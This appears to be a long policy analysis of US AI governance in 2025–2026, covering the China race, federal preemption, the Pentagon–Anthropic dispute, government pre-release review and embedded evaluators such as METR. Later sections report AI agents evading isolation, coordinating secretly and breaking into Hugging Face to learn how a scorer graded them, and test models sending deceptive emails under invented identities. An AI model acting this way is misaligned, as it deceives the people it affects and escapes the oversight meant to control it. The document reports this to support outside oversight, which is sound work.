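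The warning was a weak argument against testing. If a law required four weeks of tests before every release, each model would reach customers four weeks later, but the developer could train the next one during the tests. The country's lead in released models would therefore shrink by four weeks in total, however many models were tested, and its lead in unreleased models might not shrink at all. The warning was a stronger argument against the bill's power to block a release, but that power would have applied only to unreasonably dangerous models, and a safety-first racer is supposed to stop in that case anyway.

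After the veto, the industry tried to stop the states from regulating AI at all. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

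Companies reasonably object to following fifty sets of rules. The obvious solution is a single federal rule, which could be as strict as SB 1047. Overriding state laws before a federal rule exists removes the states' conditions without replacing them. Many of the 99 senators who voted against such an override also wanted to beat China, so the China argument has limits even among politicians who accept it. In the meantime, California passed SB 53, a narrower transparency law.

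Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) expects the argument to be about whether a federal law should be a floor that states can build on or a ceiling they can't exceed.

### Money on both sides

In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. It raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs of its own, including one for California.

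Later that year, two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to the group's advocacy arm, at most a fifth of what Leading the Future had raised. The money was for candidates who favour transparency rules for developers, oppose overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones, and support export controls to keep America ahead of authoritarian rivals.

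Both funds therefore appeal to fear of China, and both would help their donors. Leading the Future's donors would face fewer rules. Anthropic would face more rules, but so would its American competitors, and its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips. Unlike Leading the Future, Public First wants safeguards to accompany the American lead, though none of those in Anthropic's announcement would require anyone to slow down.

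Brockman's position has become less clear since he and Altman called for limits on AI capabilities. Leading the Future could now support candidates who would put such limits into law, and whether it does would be better evidence of its founders' priorities than another essay.

### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that national security had for too long been used as a disguise for regulation. CAISI would be industry's main government contact for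 testing, evaluate foreign AI systems, and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

Like OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission, the new names don't count as dilution by the test this reference uses, because neither institute had the power to stop a model. Both continued testing. The British change mostly shifted emphasis towards dangers that defence and police officials already recognised. The American change went further, because it gave a testing body the added job of helping one side in a competition.

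CAISI's work on DeepSeek shows how one evaluation can serve both of the institute's jobs. It found that a version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. This is useful safety evidence, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. It is also good advertising for American models, and an institute with this mandate has less to gain from publishing a comparison in which they do worse.

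### What Beijing wants

American policy assumes that China is racing for the same thing. In 2024 this was still a forecast. Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "wakes up to AGI", and advised planning as if it would. A year later the Action Plan described the race as a fact, so the argument had now dropped a condition from its premise as well as from its conclusion.

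Many China specialists think Beijing mainly wants to put AI to use. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national strategy, focuses on using AI across industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the party has long asked what a technology can do for its goals five years from now. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require.

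Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI. Elsewhere he describes Chinese developers as racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. The gap in spending is consistent with this. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts Alibaba's planned AI investment at more than $53 billion over three years, while Anthropic alone has signed compute commitments many times larger. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

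Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance and is writing a paper on the subject with Transformer's author, calls the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. There is some evidence for this. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

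Chinese models are about three months behind American ones by the most recent measure. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) reports that China's military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In July, Anthropic again asked for tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

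These two bodies of evidence conflict less than the people who cite them suggest, because one is about what the Chinese government wants and the other is about what Chinese companies can do. A government interested mainly in factories can still have companies three months behind the frontier. That gap limits how long the United States can pause, whatever Beijing's motives. But if Beijing isn't racing for AGI, it has less reason to hurry when America slows down and more reason to accept an agreement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive and author, says the common belief that China wouldn't slow down if America did is "complete BS". He is too confident, since nobody has tried it, but the belief he rejects is also untested.

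It is unclear how far China's priorities are a choice. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for companies with few advanced chips and little capital. If so, the chip controls may be one reason that China looks uninterested in AGI, and removing them could change its aims. This gives some support to the controls, but supporters who use this argument can't also treat China's determination to reach AGI first as an established fact.

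### A pace limited by the lead

Anthropic's May paper makes the most detailed case for extending the US lead over China. The company estimates that closing loopholes in export controls and stopping large-scale distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an analysis that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also repeats the argument that a close race makes developers and governments less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025.

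A lead of that length would change how much delay a safety-first country could accept. The table uses the earlier lead budget, with one month in reserve and a rival that continues at the leader's normal speed. The last column applies the six-month delay Aschenbrenner had in mind.

| Lead at the start | Longest full stop | Longest period at half speed | After a six-month stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 4 months | Rival is 3 months ahead |
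| 12 months | 11 months | 22 months | Leader is 6 months ahead |
| 24 months | 23 months | 46 months | Leader is 18 months ahead |

It is unclear whether the controls can produce such a lead. They have been in force since 2022, and the gap is still only a few months. Anthropic blames smuggling, other loopholes and distillation. It also rejects the objection that scarcity makes Chinese developers more inventive, arguing that better algorithms come from experiments, which need chips too. Chhabra, who had helped to create the controls and later joined Anthropic, told the Senate in December 2025 that chips were the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. He also faulted the Biden administration, in which he had served, for acting too slowly (Chhabra 2025). He may be right about chips, and tighter controls might achieve what loose ones haven't. But Kimi K3.1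 Pro closed most of the gap five months after Anthropic's paper, despite stronger American defences against distillation. A year's lead therefore seems too uncertain to plan around.

ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of not questioning its beliefs and being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The charge is too harsh, since Anthropic responds to objections in its paper and warns that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers to sell models, so it would benefit from the policies it supports even if its safety argument were wrong.

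*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Amodei argues that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the CCP, so that America doesn't lose its lead. If a slowdown went further, Amodei expects that Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies are avoiding, and perhaps gain the power to dominate democracies militarily.

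This restores the half of the argument that Washington had left out, and it explains why Amodei asks for pacing and chip controls together. It also amounts to a competitor clause for a whole country, because the permitted slowdown depends on China's progress and not on how dangerous the models are. If China drew level, this rule would not let America slow down at all, even if the newest American model had failed every safety test. Amodei could reply that this is why he also wants coordination with China, but the problem remains until there is some.

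Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would be ahead in. Higher test scores aren't enough to build drones, which also require factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers. Bauschard also points out that Amodei fears AI may escape human control, yet assumes in discussing China that AI will obey whichever government owns it. A large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. By that reasoning, the 24-month lead in the table gives the United States more time for safety, but also gives China more reason to prevent it from using that time.

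Both governments answered Amodei's essay within two days. Trump told reporters that "we can put guardrails" but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. He said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted some safety measures, provided the country didn't lose its edge.

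China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Chinese researchers told the state-run Global Times that Amodei wanted to cooperate with China and contain it at the same time, which is a fair description of his plan. One of them, Liu Shaoshan, thought the argument would also change the companies that make it. When people describe AI as the technology that will determine national security, he said, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

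## Governments as customers and reviewers of frontier models

A government that regards an AI company as strategic infrastructure will want to use its models and to examine new ones early. Both roles can help a safety-first race strategy. A big customer can demand careful testing before it pays, and a reviewer can hold back a model that a developer under financial pressure would have released. But a customer can also demand that a developer drop its conditions, and a reviewer may care more about which country gains from a model than about whether anyone can control it. In 2026 the United States government bought, tested, blocked and cleared frontier models, and it did all four with Anthropic's models.

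### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic even though Amodei's entente strategy depends on democracies using AI for military superiority. Both sides accept most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contract terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and couldn't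 see directly how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but thought that today's models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. The weapons restriction works much like a stop condition, because it would lapse once models became reliable enough, although Amodei named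 no test for that reliability.

In a January memorandum from the Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days. He also wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. The department could have used its buying power to reward careful testing, but Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, and may have partly meant agreement between offices, but the sentence puts speed ahead of caution and gives no circumstances in which caution would come first. By the test for capture, this is the argument for leading used for military advantage.

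The department's better argument was that an elected government should decide how its military fights, within the law, and that a supplier shouldn't hold a veto. It also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. So they disagreed mostly about who decides. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

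At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Anthropic received new contract language before the deadline but said that it "made virtually no progress" on the two uses, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

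At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic could bear losing the Pentagon as a customer, since the agreement was worth up to $100 million a year, about 0.3% of its annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the Pentagon, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces. The Justice Department later told the court in California that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That ban was much narrower than the one Hegseth had announced.

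The refusal barely limited what the military could buy. Hours after the government cut Anthropic off, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement could allow surveillance of Americans. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that by May, seven companies had signed agreements for classified systems, where Claude had previously been the only model permitted.

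Anthropic kept its two restrictions in the same month that it dropped its general duty to pause. The restrictions were probably easier to defend because they named particular uses, so everyone knew when the customer was asking Anthropic to lift them, and because refusing those uses didn't slow the company's research.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, and the court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back door into Claude once a customer had deployed it. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company, but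 the judge noted that the department had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic immediately after blacklisting it. She also said that the department was free to choose its own suppliers.

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing military purchases during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing authorised national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

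The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and defence work, at least for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected that the court would probably agree.

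Katsas's reasoning could affect other developers. Safety training changes a model's design so that it refuses some tasks, and under this ruling an official may treat a company's ability to make such changes as a security risk. A military has good reason to worry about suppliers who might alter its software, but a developer that expects the government to punish refusals has a reason to train its models to refuse less.

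### Testing before release

Meanwhile, the government was expanding its role as a reviewer. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the originals to August 2024, and CAISI had since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI tests models before and after release for abilities relevant to national security. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, its parent agency.

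Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators can then see what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its protections, which a test of the public version might miss. Experts from across the government can take part, some of them in classified settings, and the results are meant to prompt developers to improve their products voluntarily. CAISI had no power to block a release. Even so, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

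Anthropic's Mythos model was a large part of the reason. Its announcement in April that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking alarmed officials, some of whom began to talk of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump chose something much weaker. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order he signed on 2 June, review works in three steps:

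1. Agencies design classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

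Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly rules out using it to require a licence or permit for new models. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Like the tests in California's SB 1047, the review would shorten the American lead only once, in this case by up to 30 days. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warned that companies that stay out might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

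### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after Trump ruled out licences, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed one to give almost any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

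Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department had the power to do this. Officials cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied it to foreigners in general and didn't explain which military uses the models enabled. Export law also covers the release of a technology, such as handing over source code, but someone who queries Claude gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department could reply that a rival can copy a model by distilling its answers. However, export rules don't normally treat the possibility of extracting a technology as a release.

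Access to the models returned in stages. About 100 organisations regained Mythos 5 first, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, citing an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that an export ends up with the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

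The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 instead of sending it a letter, so on 26 June the company launched the model only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said he was working towards a general release. Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI approval. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly have refused the request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. That seems right. The government had just taken Anthropic's best models off the market, so it didn't need a formal power to delay OpenAI's.

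### A private framework and a public accord

The June order required a voluntary framework, which officials finished on time at the start of August. They briefed a few large companies on it at the White House. Those companies hadn't seen the details beforehand, according to Semafor. The administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders know its contents only from people familiar with them.

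*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either term. Companies submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and a mix of officials reviews them for up to 30 days. Open-weight models appear to be excluded, including the Chinese models closest to the American frontier, which worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review would have had little effect on them anyway.

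On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Nvidia and Meta. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models. They should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. They should also ensure that their models don't hack into other systems in unintended ways, which models from three of the signatories had recently done.

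*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei said it was only "a start". The accord creates no legal duty and gives the government no part in release decisions. If an auditor finds that a company's controls have failed, the board committee is responsible for getting them fixed, but the accord doesn't require the company to hold a model back until they are.

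| | What reviewers examine | Who sees the result | Whether the government can refuse a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| May testing agreements | Abilities and risks that bear on national security | CAISI, other agencies and the developer | No |
| June executive order | Hacking ability | The NSA and other agencies, which share assessments "as appropriate" | No |
| Letter of 12 June | Risk of foreign access | The Commerce Department and Anthropic | Yes, by requiring an export licence, on disputed legal grounds |
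| August framework | Undefined national security risks of closed models | Officials from several parts of the administration | Not formally, as far as outsiders know |
| September accord | The company's own controls, including those on alignment | Internal and outside auditors and the company's board committee | No |

### Secret tests and secret rules

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees these measures together as a licensing system that Congress never approved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, likewise described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything Biden had introduced. Smaller and open-source developers worry that if customers come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, companies that can't submit their models will lose sales, however safe those models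 are.

The think tank also fears favouritism. It imagines a president giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model while denying it to the Democrats, or approving a model from a company in which his family had invested while blocking a competitor's. It offers no evidence that either has happened. Its best real example is Anthropic, which received the June letter while fighting the same administration in court. But it concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days and OpenAI's stayed in limited release for 12, which isn't a glaring difference. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether the two companies deserved different treatment.

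Governments have good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A detailed test of whether a model can break into government networks could show attackers where the weaknesses are. The NSA knows attack methods that it can't share with a university or a non-profit. Published tests also become less reliable once developers tune their models to them.

None of this justifies keeping the rules secret. The government could hide its test questions and still publish which kinds of model it reviews, how long a review may last, what finding would justify a delay and how a company can appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, provided disclosure is mandatory and courts can review how the power is used. Similarly, Anthropic said after the June letter that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through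 a process in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Bills now before Congress would create a power of this kind.

### Loss of control or national advantage

Even a fair and open review helps a safety-first strategy only if reviewers look for the right danger. Reviewers concerned about loss of control check whether a model might deceive its developers, escape from a test environment or pursue goals of its own. A model that might do so is dangerous whoever owns it, and the remedy is to stop using or training it until someone has fixed the problem. If reviewers are concerned about national advantage, they consider who would gain from the model. For a model that is very good at hacking, the remedy is then to keep it from adversaries and give it to American defenders first.

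The government can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Under the June order, exceptional hacking ability is a reason for government agencies and selected partners to use a model early. The letter to Anthropic was aimed at foreigners, but an AI that its developer can't control is no safer when an American uses it.

The testing centre's current mandate leans towards national advantage. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's new name and describes its focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Besides its work on foreign systems, the centre is meant to help ensure American dominance of international standards. Loss of control isn't listed, but "such as" leaves room for it, and this year's break-ins by AI agents certainly make the risk demonstrable.

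The two kinds of review overlap, because tests of hacking ability can also show models going outside the test they were given. Nolan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary users wouldn't necessarily see the same behaviour.

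Officials may find such behaviour too late if they see only models that are ready to launch. The OpenAI agents that later broke into Hugging Face began coordinating in early May, while testing an unreleased model, so a review just before release would have missed the start of that coordination. By the time a finished model reaches officials, its developer may have used earlier versions for months. The August framework reportedly limits the developer's employees' access to a model during its review, but for 30 days at most.

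## Outside evaluators and binding law

In September 2026 Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, where they could examine a model long before launch. Anthropic has since done this, but its evaluators have no power to stop anything. Only a law could give them or a regulator that power over every developer, and most laws now in force don't.

### What an outside check needs

An outsider needs access, independence, freedom to publish and a consequence for failure to hold a company to a stop condition. For example, a policy might require a developer to stop training once a model can do some dangerous task. An evaluator who can't examine unreleased models won't know when that happens, and one who needs the developer's money may interpret unclear results in its favor. If the developer can suppress the findings, the public has to rely on the company's own account. If a bad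 finding has no consequence, the developer can continue training.

Evaluators also need claims that are definite enough to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival developers could then copy safety methods that they can't easily discuss in private, and scientists who don't profit from speed could join the debate. Readers could also judge how well the evaluators had done their work, which would make it harder for a company to choose lenient ones. A stop condition still requires a yes-or-no answer, so evaluators would have to publish a verdict along with the evidence.

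### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added a team from METR. The company also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

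Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. Government reviewers who see a model for 30 days before launch have much less access.

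Six people can't follow everything that thousands of employees do, but checking a few named conditions takes fewer people than supervising a whole company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has only about 35 staff and argues that it couldn't even record what Anthropic is doing. But in a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring system, listed in METR's *Updates*, two people, one from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses.

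Payment is a bigger problem with Accenture than with METR. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. A month later, it wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture could survive losing the contract, but its evaluation team has a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

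METR is funded by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct. It does accept large amounts of free model use, which Gyges considers close to payment because model use is what these companies sell. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through the research institute RAND to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies.

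Gyges's conclusion that METR was never meaningfully independent is too strong, given METR's conduct. The ties are real, and financial auditors would have to avoid many of them. But in May, METR (2026) published its finding that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR would have been unlikely to publish that if it only wanted to please Anthropic. It then reviewed the changes that Anthropic planned to make in response.

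Anthropic can demand redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories, but it can't veto METR's findings. METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic has removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Readers can therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't judge it for themselves, which Cotra would like them to be able to do.

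The arrangement has already corrected one misleading impression. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. Without an outsider who could read both versions, the public would have had little reason to suspect that the company was so close to that threshold.

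Anthropic has no duty to pause if the evaluators object, and it can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR once stated, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not intended to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". It has since gained much more access, but no additional authority.

### How far the bank comparison holds

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Large American banks have government examiners on their premises, with continuing access to documents and staff, so the comparison is fair on access.

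The comparison with bank examiners fails because they have authority that METR lacks. A bank can't send its examiners away, and the agencies behind them can impose fines, remove executives and order a bank to stop a practice. Gyges therefore calls the comparison a "malicious lie". That charge is unfair, since Amodei mentioned banking only as a precedent and asked governments to make the arrangement compulsory. But a reader could easily have thought that METR has similar powers.

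Bank supervision also shows that supervisors can stay independent when industry funds them. National banks pay fees that fund their federal supervisor, but the supervisor sets the fees, so a bank can't punish a strict examiner by withholding them. Governments could fund AI evaluators through a similar levy and assign them to companies. Anthropic's arrangement is better than bank supervision in one respect, because most of what bank examiners find stays confidential.

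Legal power doesn't guarantee timely action either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but hadn't forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. A regulator that can stop an AI company may hesitate in the same way, especially if the evidence is ambiguous and stopping would cause enormous losses.

In *Send Them In*, Leicht proposes a middle course in which the US government empowers third-party evaluators and secures their access to frontier companies. Officials would get expertise they can't easily hire, and the evaluators would no longer need an invitation from the companies. Anthropic plans to publish its own proposal on government support for embedded evaluators by 15 December.

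### An investigation by invitation

The best example so far of an outside inquiry into an AI accident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents it was testing isolated from one another, but METR reported that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work.

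OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. They had planned to stay two days, but after they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data, and they spent six days there in total. They obtained about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

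The investigators had deep access, but only to a narrow subject. OpenAI chose the dates and questions, and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents had done, but could not judge whether OpenAI had responded well or would prevent a repeat.

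METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Its need for future invitations was a more serious threat to its independence. METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this had affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the admission also shows that evaluators who depend on voluntary access can soften a report without being asked.

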